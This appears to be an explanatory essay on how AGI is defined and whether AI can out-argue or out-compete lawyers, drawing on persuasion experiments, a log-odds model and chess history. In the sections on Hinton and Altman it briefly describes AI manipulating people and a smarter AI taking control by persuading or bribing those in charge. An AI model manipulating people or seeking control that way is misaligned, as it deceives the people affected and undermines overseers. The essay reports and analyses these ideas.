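# Artificial general intelligence and the point at which AI could outperform human professionals in argument and legal reasoning

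## Artificial general intelligence and the work of lawyers: the basic ideas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Some researchers, executives and lawyers go further and predict that, after a certain point, no human will be able to out-argue an AI or compete with it for professional work. Law is their usual example because so much of it is reading, writing and arguing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists legal analysis, software development and clinical diagnosis among the work that AGI would automate.

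In practice, the prediction concerns a client choosing whom to hire, a judge deciding whose submissions to rely on, and an opponent deciding whom to send into the courtroom. Whether any of them could still do better with a human than with an AI depends on the AI, the human and the part of the job, and confident answers tend to leave at least one of these unspecified.

### Language models and agents

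A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and to work through a problem before answering. In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reported the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting words is a broader skill than it sounds. Doing it well, he argues, requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so users can ask for an open-ended range of things. The same model will attempt a poem, a tax computation or a defence to a claim for unpaid rent.

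A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back so the model can produce the next step. If asked for the deadline for bringing a lawsuit, a model on its own answers from what it learned in training, while an agent can search a database of judgments, open the relevant cases, draft a memo and check each citation.

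Developers call the surrounding program a harness, and it can change results a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, which places an agent in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goals. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, conclude that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its tools. They concede that this has an odd consequence, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

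The leading AI systems of December 2026 are very capable. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites AI runs that translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux and drafted patches for them.

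AI ability is still uneven across tasks, so legal performance has to be measured directly. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate an ordinary computer. Mathematics is also a poor guide to law in one respect, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but no program can check in that way whether a settlement offer was wise or a closing speech convincing.

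### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It has never had an agreed test. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg told the *Financial Times* that month that such declarations were premature. The three may well agree about what the model can do and disagree only about whether to call it AGI.

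AGI is hard to define partly because the term covers both generality and level of skill, which Musser treats as separate. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A definition of AGI has to set a minimum for both by stating what work it covers and which people the AI has to match.

OpenAI set its threshold for AGI in its 2018 charter. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the paper, has since described a lower level, "minimal AGI", in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind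 co-founder, sets the most demanding threshold of the four. Kantrowitz interviewed him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026).

| Definition | People to match or beat | Work covered | Lawyer the AI would have to match or beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not further specified | Most economically valuable work | One of the best, on DeepMind's reading; none, if law falls outside "most" |
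| Levels of AGI: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | An average one |
| Levels of AGI: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | A good one |
| Levels of AGI: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | One of the best |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | Cognitive tasks they typically perform | None, read literally; an average one, on DeepMind's reading |
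| Hassabis's AGI | The greatest human minds | All human cognitive capabilities | The best there has ever been |

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. Because the definition covers only "most" work, an AI that outperformed people in programming, accounting and logistics might meet it while still being worse than every trial lawyer at trial work.

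Morris and colleagues raise a different objection. A system creates economic value only when it is deployed, and legal or social barriers may keep a capable system out of use. If courts refuse to hear AI advocates, for example, an AI that would win every case creates no economic value as an advocate. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed.

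The percentiles compare a system only with people who already have the skill in question. Its English writing would be compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and by the same rule its contract drafting would be compared with that of people who draft contracts. Out of a thousand lawyers, a Competent system would do at least as well as about 500, an Expert system at least as well as about 900, and an Exceptional system at least as well as about 990.

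But the rating covers most tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't specify the proportion, though they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100%. So a system could be rated "Expert AGI" and still be weak at law. An AI could also outperform lawyers without being AGI. The rating scheme has a separate column for narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but does nothing else.

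Legg's minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Most people never draft a pleading or cross-examine anyone, so on a literal reading the definition doesn't require the AI to do legal work. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equate it with the Competent level, which makes the average lawyer the benchmark for legal tasks. These readings differ widely, and people who forecast "minimal AGI" seldom say which one they mean. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) falls somewhere between them, since its standard is a well-educated adult, who may never have read a statute.

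Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, as well as physical skill. It would have to come up with a new theory, not just solve a known problem. The counterpart in law would be something like the 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy, which American courts later came to recognise. Very few lawyers have done anything comparable. Hassabis nonetheless expects this kind of AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman prefers the term "professional-grade AGI".

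Superintelligence is AI that performs well above the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its definitions also vary. For Morris and colleagues, it means outperforming every human, which in law would mean every living lawyer. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. In a lawsuit, that would be like defeating a firm of tens of thousands of lawyers that had ten years to prepare. Hassabis uses the word only for abilities beyond any human brain, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

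Given this spread, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping AGI as a milestone and asking about specific capabilities instead, because an AI can excel at one task and fail at a related one. The capabilities it lists concern dangers such as cyberattacks, but the advice also applies to law.

### The parts of a lawyer's job

Legal research means finding the statutes and decisions that bear on a problem and working out whether they are still good law. Drafting means writing contracts, pleadings, witness statements and written submissions. Document review means sifting through thousands of emails and files for the few that are relevant. All three tasks consist entirely of working with text.

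Advising a client involves more than writing. A lawyer can put an opinion in a letter, but the opinion depends on facts that the client may have forgotten, misunderstood or chosen to leave out, and the lawyer usually needs a conversation to learn them. The lawyer also has to judge what the client wants, which may be an apology or a quick end to the matter rather than the largest possible sum. Negotiation often happens entirely by email, but it still depends on things outside the written record, such as how badly the other side needs a deal and whether a threat to walk away is real.

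A lawyer questioning a witness has to listen to each answer, notice any hesitation and decide within a second or two whether to press the point. Oral argument is closer to text, but the advocate still has to answer a judge's interruptions on the spot without conceding the case. Software can turn speech into text and back again, so an AI could take part in either exchange, but a transcript of a cross-examination leaves out much of what a jury reacts to.

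The last part differs in kind from the others. A lawyer must keep the client's secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and never knowingly mislead the court. If the work is careless, the client can sue and a regulator can take away the lawyer's licence. An AI can produce writing that meets all these standards, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so someone else has to answer for the work. No definition of AGI covers this responsibility, because all of them concern ability.

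Junior lawyers do most of the text-only tasks. Martin (2025), in *When asking "What if AGI…?" is essential planning for lawyers*, lists document review, research, first-draft memoranda and basic client communication as the daily work of junior associates, and expects AGI to do these more accurately and cheaply than people. He thinks human judgment may remain better in client contact, strategy and creative problem-solving. He offers no test of this forecast. But because the tasks he lists are junior work, an AI's results on written tasks are better evidence of how it compares with a second-year associate than with the partner who takes the case to trial.

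### How to compare a human with an AI

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Burnell and colleagues argue that the tasks should vary in difficulty and format, an independent party should audit them, and the test items should stay private. A system that has already seen the solutions may be recalling them. This problem is serious in law, because old bar exam questions circulate with model answers, and a model that correctly predicts the outcome of a published case may have been trained on the judgment. Burnell and colleagues also warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. An average over many runs hides that variation, which matters to a client who relies on a single run.

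Many legal tasks have no agreed correct answer, so researchers use blind comparisons, in which graders do not know whether a human or an AI wrote each answer. The organisers remove names, put all answers into one format and shuffle them, and the graders score each answer or pick the better of two. Blinding guards against bias for and against AI, since some graders mark a machine down and others give it credit for fluency. It can fail because models have recognisable habits of style that may let graders guess the author. Graders may also prefer a well-written answer that gets the law wrong, unless they look up the authorities.

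Both methods need a human baseline, the group of people whose performance counts as the human score. The choice of group can decide the result. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working on the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. That is reasonable for general cognition but would be badly misleading on a legal task. Lawyers make up well under one per cent of adults in a country such as the United States, so an AI at the 99th percentile of that sample could still rank below nearly every lawyer in it.

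Suppose a hundred lawyers and an AI each write a memo on the same facts, and graders who don't know who wrote each memo rank the AI's above seventy of the lawyers'. The AI has done better than the average lawyer but not as well as a good one. Newspapers could accurately report either that AI outperforms lawyers or that the best lawyers remain well ahead.

The human baseline also depends on which tools people may use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in such tests should have them, including AI-powered ones, but suggest that the answer should follow real practice, so a self-driving car would be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. Practising lawyers use legal databases, so comparing an AI with lawyers working from memory favours the AI. If the lawyers also have an AI assistant, the test instead measures whether a human still adds anything to the AI. Genewein and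 colleagues note the underlying difficulty that the human baseline keeps rising as tools improve.

For the client, the judge and the opponent, the right baseline depends on who would otherwise argue the case. A large company in a merger dispute can hire one of the best advocates in the country, so an AI has to beat that person to be worth choosing on quality alone. A tenant with a small claim may be choosing between an AI and no lawyer at all.

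## What it means to say that people can no longer out-argue or out-compete AI

The prediction that people will lose every argument to AI means different things to its best-known supporters, and one of them seems to have meant different things by it in different interviews.

### What Hinton and Altman said

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. He said of AI systems that "if you had a debate with them about anything, you'd lose". TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes the remark but identifies its source only as "a recent interview shared on Reddit". Hinton made the remark no later than 4 September 2025, when Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* covered the same interview.

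Hinton's other interviews from the period don't fit the remark's apparent meaning, that any person would already lose to an AI on any subject. In July 2025, on One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he rated AI systems "about as persuasive as a person" and expected them to become much more so. That October, he told the comedian Jon Stewart that a friend who knows a subject well is "probably a bit better than the large language model" (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). In February 2026, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that AI systems were "almost as good as a person" at persuading people (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026).

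If a knowledgeable friend can still argue better than an AI, then some people would win some debates. Hinton probably meant that an ordinary listener would lose a debate on any subject, because the AI has a fair amount of knowledge about every subject and the listener doesn't.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones these estimates describe. Hinton also told Tyson that a model answers any question like "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs". Even then, that description was too harsh for some subjects, since in the same conversation he called the models "pretty good at math" and said that some win gold medals.

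Hinton's forecasts are much bolder. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* quotes him telling CNBC that an AI more intelligent than people would be "much better than any person at persuading us". Being better than any person is a much higher standard than beating "you". He had given a reason to expect this in an October 2023 *60 Minutes* interview, which Fortune (2024) recalled, when he said that AI systems would have learned from every novel ever written and from all of Machiavelli. This explains where an AI could learn persuasive techniques, but not why reading about them would be enough to beat the people who practise them.

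Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different prediction the same month. In a social media post on 24 October 2023, US time, he said that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

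Altman's post gives an order of events but no dates. It also treats persuasion and intelligence as separate abilities, whereas for Hinton, AI is more intelligent than people in the sense that they would lose a debate with it. If Altman is right, losing an argument to an AI is weak evidence that the AI knows better, because AI will have developed its skill at persuasion before its intelligence.

### Five different claims

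An AI out-talks a person if it wins over the audience or judge more often than that person would with the same case. It out-competes human professionals if buyers choose it over them after weighing quality, cost, speed, trust and legal permission. People who predict either outcome often rely on evidence about something else, such as how well an AI writes or how often it is right. These are separate claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

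| Claim about the AI | What to measure | A case where only this claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| It is more fluent | Readers' ratings of how clear and well written the text is, whatever its content | A polished memo relies on a repealed statute, and every reader who checks it throws it away |
| It is more persuasive | The change in an audience's agreement, in percentage points against a control group | A clumsy but touching story moves a crowd towards a false belief, though a judge would ignore it |
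| It wins more often before a trained judge | The share of decisions in its favour, against a human's share with the same cases | A dry, badly written point about a filing deadline wins at trial, and an appeal court reverses the decision |
| It is more often correct | The share of answers that match an independent standard, such as a proof or a fact that emerges later | A program prints "claim fails" without reasons, and is right more often than lawyers but convinces nobody |
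| Buyers choose it more often for paid work | The share of jobs that go to the AI and not to a professional | A worse service costs a hundredth as much, and its customers can't afford a better one |

Fluency is easy to mistake for accuracy. Hinton told Tyson about John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, who testified under oath during the Watergate scandal about meetings in the Oval Office, not knowing they had been taped. Dean was sincere, and he was right about the cover-up, but he attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people at meetings they hadn't attended. Hinton argued that chatbots, like human witnesses, construct a plausible account each time instead of replaying a stored one. Listeners couldn't have picked out Dean's errors from the way he spoke; they needed the tapes.

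Persuading an audience also differs from winning a contested hearing, where an opponent answers back. To explain how a much smarter AI might take control, Hinton asked Tyson to imagine working for a class of three-year-olds who are in charge. An adult could take over by promising them free candy for a week. But nobody in the story argues the other side, and the children are too young to assess the offer. In court, an opponent would ask what happens after the week ends. A trained judge would also have to give reasons for the decision, and a promise of candy would not hold up as a reason on appeal. Judges can still be persuaded, but an AI's effect on a lone listener is poor evidence of how it would do against an opponent.

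People may reject an AI that outperforms a human professional, or choose one that performs worse. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that people trust other people far more than they trust AI, even when they shouldn't: "The AI doctor is better, but you want the human". Yet he also said that users had consistently named ChatGPT as the technology product they trusted most, at a time when its errors were a worse problem. Altman sells ChatGPT, so his account of its reputation deserves some caution. But the two observations are compatible, since people may trust a chatbot more than other software and still want a human for anything serious.

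Altman's own company, OpenAI, was paying for human expertise at the time. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him in the interview how OpenAI's managers learn to deal with countries such as Saudi Arabia, which have different legal codes and expectations of a deal. "We bring in experts," Altman said. He would have been surprised if GPT-6, then unreleased, made them unnecessary.

### Which people, on which subjects and for how long

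Each of the five claims also needs to specify which people AI is being compared with. Beating the average professional is very different from beating the best, and Hinton expects them to happen far apart in time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he expects the gap between the best AI and Albert Einstein to close within the next 20 years, but "maybe not in the next few years".

A team of people can be harder to beat than any of its members because they catch one another's mistakes, but AI systems can form teams too. Hinton told Tyson about a Microsoft system in which several copies of a model take different roles, discuss a patient and reach better diagnoses than most doctors. It would be fairer to compare a committee of copies with a committee of doctors or, in a large lawsuit, with a whole law firm.

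For people's jobs, the most important comparison is with a person who uses AI. Hinton told One Decision about his niece, who answers letters for a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts it and she checks it, which takes five minutes, so one person with a chatbot can do the work of five without one. Hinton added that this need not eliminate jobs where people want much more of the service, as they do with healthcare, but that demand for many other things is limited. Professionals could therefore lose work to colleagues who use AI long before any AI can outperform those colleagues. As long as a lawyer with an AI does better than the AI alone, a client with a lot at stake has a reason to pay for the lawyer.

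Whether people can out-argue AI can also depend on the range of subjects. An AI might lose to a tax specialist on tax, to a patent specialist on patents and to a different person in every other field, and still be a better all-round arguer than any of them. Hinton's remark to Stewart about the knowledgeable friend fits this picture, but his "about anything" is easy to mistake for the stronger claim that nobody could beat the AI on any subject.

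Who argues better also depends on whether the argument is written or made in person. In writing, an AI can read a long submission and answer it within minutes, and the reader sees only the words. In person, the audience also sees the speaker, who can watch their reactions and drop an argument that is going badly.

Finally, a run of victories shows that AI is ahead now, but not that people will never catch up. The stronger claim requires a further argument that also covers people using tools nobody has built yet.

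The statement has 160 possible versions, which combine five claims, four kinds of opponent (an average professional, the best one, a team, and a person using AI), and two options each for subject, medium and time. A person could consistently accept dozens of these versions and reject the rest.

### How much skill can do for a weak case

Even an AI that was better than every human advocate would lose cases, because the result depends on the case as well as on the advocate. A simple model separates the two. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, in this case −1.386. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and a better than even chance has positive log-odds. Suppose that:

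log-odds of winning = merits + skill gap

The merits are the log-odds of winning when two equally skilled advocates argue the case. The skill gap is how far one advocate is ahead of the other. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the score between them. A skill gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

Take a weak case that wins 20% of the time between equals. With a skill gap of 1, the log-odds are −1.386 + 1 = −0.386, which converts back to a chance of about 40%. With a gap of 3 they are 1.614, or about 83%. The same sum for other cases gives these results:

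| Chance of winning between equals | With a skill gap of 1 | With a skill gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 99% |

Even with an enormous gap of 3, an advocate would still lose one in six of the weak cases and five in six of the nearly hopeless ones. If the opponent then starts using the same AI, the gap falls to zero and the chance of winning a weak case returns to 20%. Since two copies of an unbeatable advocate can't both win the same case, "cannot be beaten" can mean at most that nobody else would do better with the same case, not that the advocate wins every case.

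A win rate on its own is a poor measure of skill because it also depends on the strength of the cases. An advocate who accepts only strong cases can win 80% of them without being any better than the opposition. Another might win only 40% but be more skilled, if an advocate no better than the opposition would have won 20% of the same cases. A study that compares an AI with lawyers therefore has to give both the same cases, and preferably have each argue both sides.

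Under the model, litigants also have a reason to buy an AI that may end up helping neither of them. In an evenly balanced dispute, if only one party has an AI with a gap of 3, that party wins 95% of the time. Once both have the AI, each wins 50% of the time again, but both are paying for it, and a party that stopped using it alone would win only 5% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that skill counts equally in every case, but a claim that a statute plainly forbids may fail however skilled the lawyer is, while a case that rests on one witness may depend almost entirely on the questioning. It also assumes that two beginners would produce the same result as two experts. Two experts probably bring out the merits more reliably. If so, the weak case would win less than 20% of the time with a strong AI on both sides.

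### Hard cases

Some debaters win by making more points than their opponent has time to answer, a tactic the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the "Gish gallop" after the creationist Duane Gish. An AI could do this better than any person, since it can produce a hundred arguments while a human is still rebutting the first. A live audience may well take the unanswered points as conceded. Court rules make the tactic less effective. The US Supreme Court, for example, limits a main brief to 13,000 words and normally gives each side half an hour to speak. An opponent with an AI could also answer all hundred points. Persuading a live audience this way wouldn't show that an AI could win before a judge or that its arguments were right.

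A brilliant advocate with a hopeless case will lose, but so would a replacement, so the loss does not mean that the advocate was out-argued in any useful sense. For the same reason, an AI's win or loss in court does not show whether it is better or worse than a lawyer. Counting wins can also miss what an advocate's skill achieved, such as reducing a sentence from ten years to six or persuading the client to settle before trial.

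If a judge refuses to hear machines, an AI will win no cases in that courtroom, however well it argues. Whether it can out-argue people depends on how it would do if the judge listened, and Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI likewise depends on what a system could do if allowed. Whether it can out-compete people also depends on legal permission, because buyers have to consider that when deciding whom to hire. If a lawyer wins by reading out the AI's submissions word for word, the AI has out-argued the other side, but the lawyer still has the job.

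Machines overtook people at chess gradually. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. This showed that a computer could beat the best human in a match, but not that it always would. Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. Kramnik then lost to Deep Fritz in 2006, and top players largely gave up such matches.

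For some years after a computer first beat the world chess champion, the strongest player was a person using a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones because they were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Over the following decade or so, the programs improved until a human partner added little at normal playing speeds.

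Chess also shows that computer help can even out a contest when both sides have it. In 1998 Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. About a month later they played again, each with a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed the result to the computers cancelling out his advantage in calculation. At the top level of correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all games are now draws.

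People still pay to watch human players, even though a program on a phone can beat them. Spectators want to see a person play, much as Altman's patient wants a human doctor. Clients may not feel the same way about lawyers, since few hire one for the enjoyment of watching them work.

The comparison between chess and law has limits. In a legal dispute, one side may start with a much stronger case and a judge has to be persuaded, whereas a chess game starts almost level and its rules determine the winner. The history of chess is also no guide to how long a lawyer with an AI would beat an AI alone, because that depends on how much the lawyer knows that the AI doesn't, such as what the client has told only the lawyer.

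### Losing a debate and being wrong

A person who loses a debate to an AI may still be right. Hinton gave a reason for this when he told Tyson that philosophers, unlike physicists, can't do an experiment when they disagree. They therefore have no way to tell "a theory that sounds really good but is wrong" from one that sounds ridiculous but is right. He gave black holes and quantum mechanics as examples of the second kind. Either might have lost a debate before an audience that had never seen the evidence.

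Much of law is closer to philosophy in this respect. Facts can come to light later, as the Watergate tapes did, but no experiment can establish how much care a reasonable employer should have taken. Cybernetic Forests raises the broader concern that words now often "persuade without regard to reality" and that language models do this on an industrial scale, though it adds that the problem is older than chatbots. On this view, winning every debate would show only that an AI is good at debating.

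Institutions often act on who wins an argument. A tenant who loses an eviction hearing has to leave, whether or not the landlord's argument was sound. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1953 that the court was infallible only because it was final. Hinton applies similar reasoning to politics, arguing that an AI that could only talk could still get things done through the people it persuaded. His example is the crowd that invaded the US Capitol in 2021, because he thinks Donald Trump talked them into it.

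The objection and the reply are both sound, and together they imply that a large skill gap is dangerous in practice. Courts can act on who wins because winning is usually some guide to who is right, and a large gap makes it a worse guide. Suppose half of an advocate's cases are strong, with an 80% chance of winning against an equally skilled opponent, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Against such opponents, 80% of the advocate's wins come from strong cases. With a skill gap of 3 in the advocate's favor, the advocate wins 99% of the strong cases and 83% of the weak ones. Only 54% of the wins then come from strong cases, so a win is barely better than a coin toss as a sign that the case was strong. If both sides use the same AI, the figure returns to 80%.

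## Whether AI persuades people better than expert humans do

The claim about persuasion is the easiest of the five to test, because a researcher can ask people what they think, let them talk to an AI or a person, and then ask again. In typed conversations with strangers, AI systems now change minds more than experts do. It is much less certain that they would outdo experts in spoken conversation, or with an opponent there to answer them.

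### From Project Debater to paid persuaders

IBM built the best-known early debating machine, Project Debater, described by Slonim and colleagues in *An autonomous debating system* (2021). In February 2019 it argued for preschool subsidies in a live spoken debate against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, and Natarajan moved more of the audience to his side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that systems of that generation could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Language models then caught up with ordinary people. Salvi and colleagues found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) that GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human in one-on-one debates when it had personal information about the other person. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized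 Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for successfully steering quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better at both. However, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies in 2025 and found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. Tadepalli explains in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

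Apart from Natarajan, the people in these comparisons were mostly members of the public. Beating them shows little about how an AI would do against someone who argues for a living.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger human opponents. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result.

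In the first experiment, each participant rated a policy proposal for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then randomly paired the participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. The typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the same proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

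To find talented amateur persuaders, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals they wanted to argue for and had three weeks to prepare. To motivate them, the researchers offered £1,000 to the best persuader among them and a bonus for each conversation, based on how the debater compared with the AI. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

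| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
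| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | The same, plus more research and about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points and the debaters by about 8, so the AI's effect was roughly one and a half times as large. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments.

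The difference is only four or five points on a hundred-point scale, but it looks larger among participants who began by opposing the proposal. After talking to an AI, 48% of them ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Still, about half the opponents who talked to the AI kept their position, so Hinton's "you'd lose" is too strong even for ordinary people facing an AI that beats champions.

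Averages might hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9. Some people held only a handful of conversations, so the researchers adjusted for the uncertainty by pulling each score towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates looked significantly better than the AI's, but chance could easily produce more than three in a set that large. The AI also led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was slightly smaller with participants who knew more about the subject.

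The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much older ChatGPT-4o. All of them predate GPT-6 Astra. They were also prompted to persuade by giving information, which ruled out many of the tactics a determined human persuader might try.

A fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money, which is harder to bring about than a change of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

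Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper overstates this result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. This is a good objection, because AppcoUK's figures for its earlier work for the charity come to about £36 a donor, and someone who doesn't mind losing 20 pence may be much harder to persuade when the sum is £36. But the experiment does remove the worry that people might tell a researcher they agree with something and then not act on it.

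### Why the AI did better

The evidence suggests that the AI's advantage more likely came from being able to write far more in the time available than from having better arguments or a better feel for its listeners.

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a debater wrote under 300. The AI's messages also contained many more checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a policy abroad. They included about 37 in a typical conversation.

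Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways, first by coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them returned to use a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters learned to write longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment alone.

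The researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to roughly the debaters' length. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The AI's speed mainly made it seem better informed to participants. When it was slowed down, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

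Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. That is a very close fit, but it concerns group averages, and the handicap changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims all at once. The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many checkable claims per conversation as the coached debaters, who made only about five, and was no more persuasive. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or perhaps the length of a message itself impresses people.

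Making many claims might persuade people for several reasons. Each claim could add a little weight. A longer list is also more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters because only the last would be a plain mistake on the listener's part.

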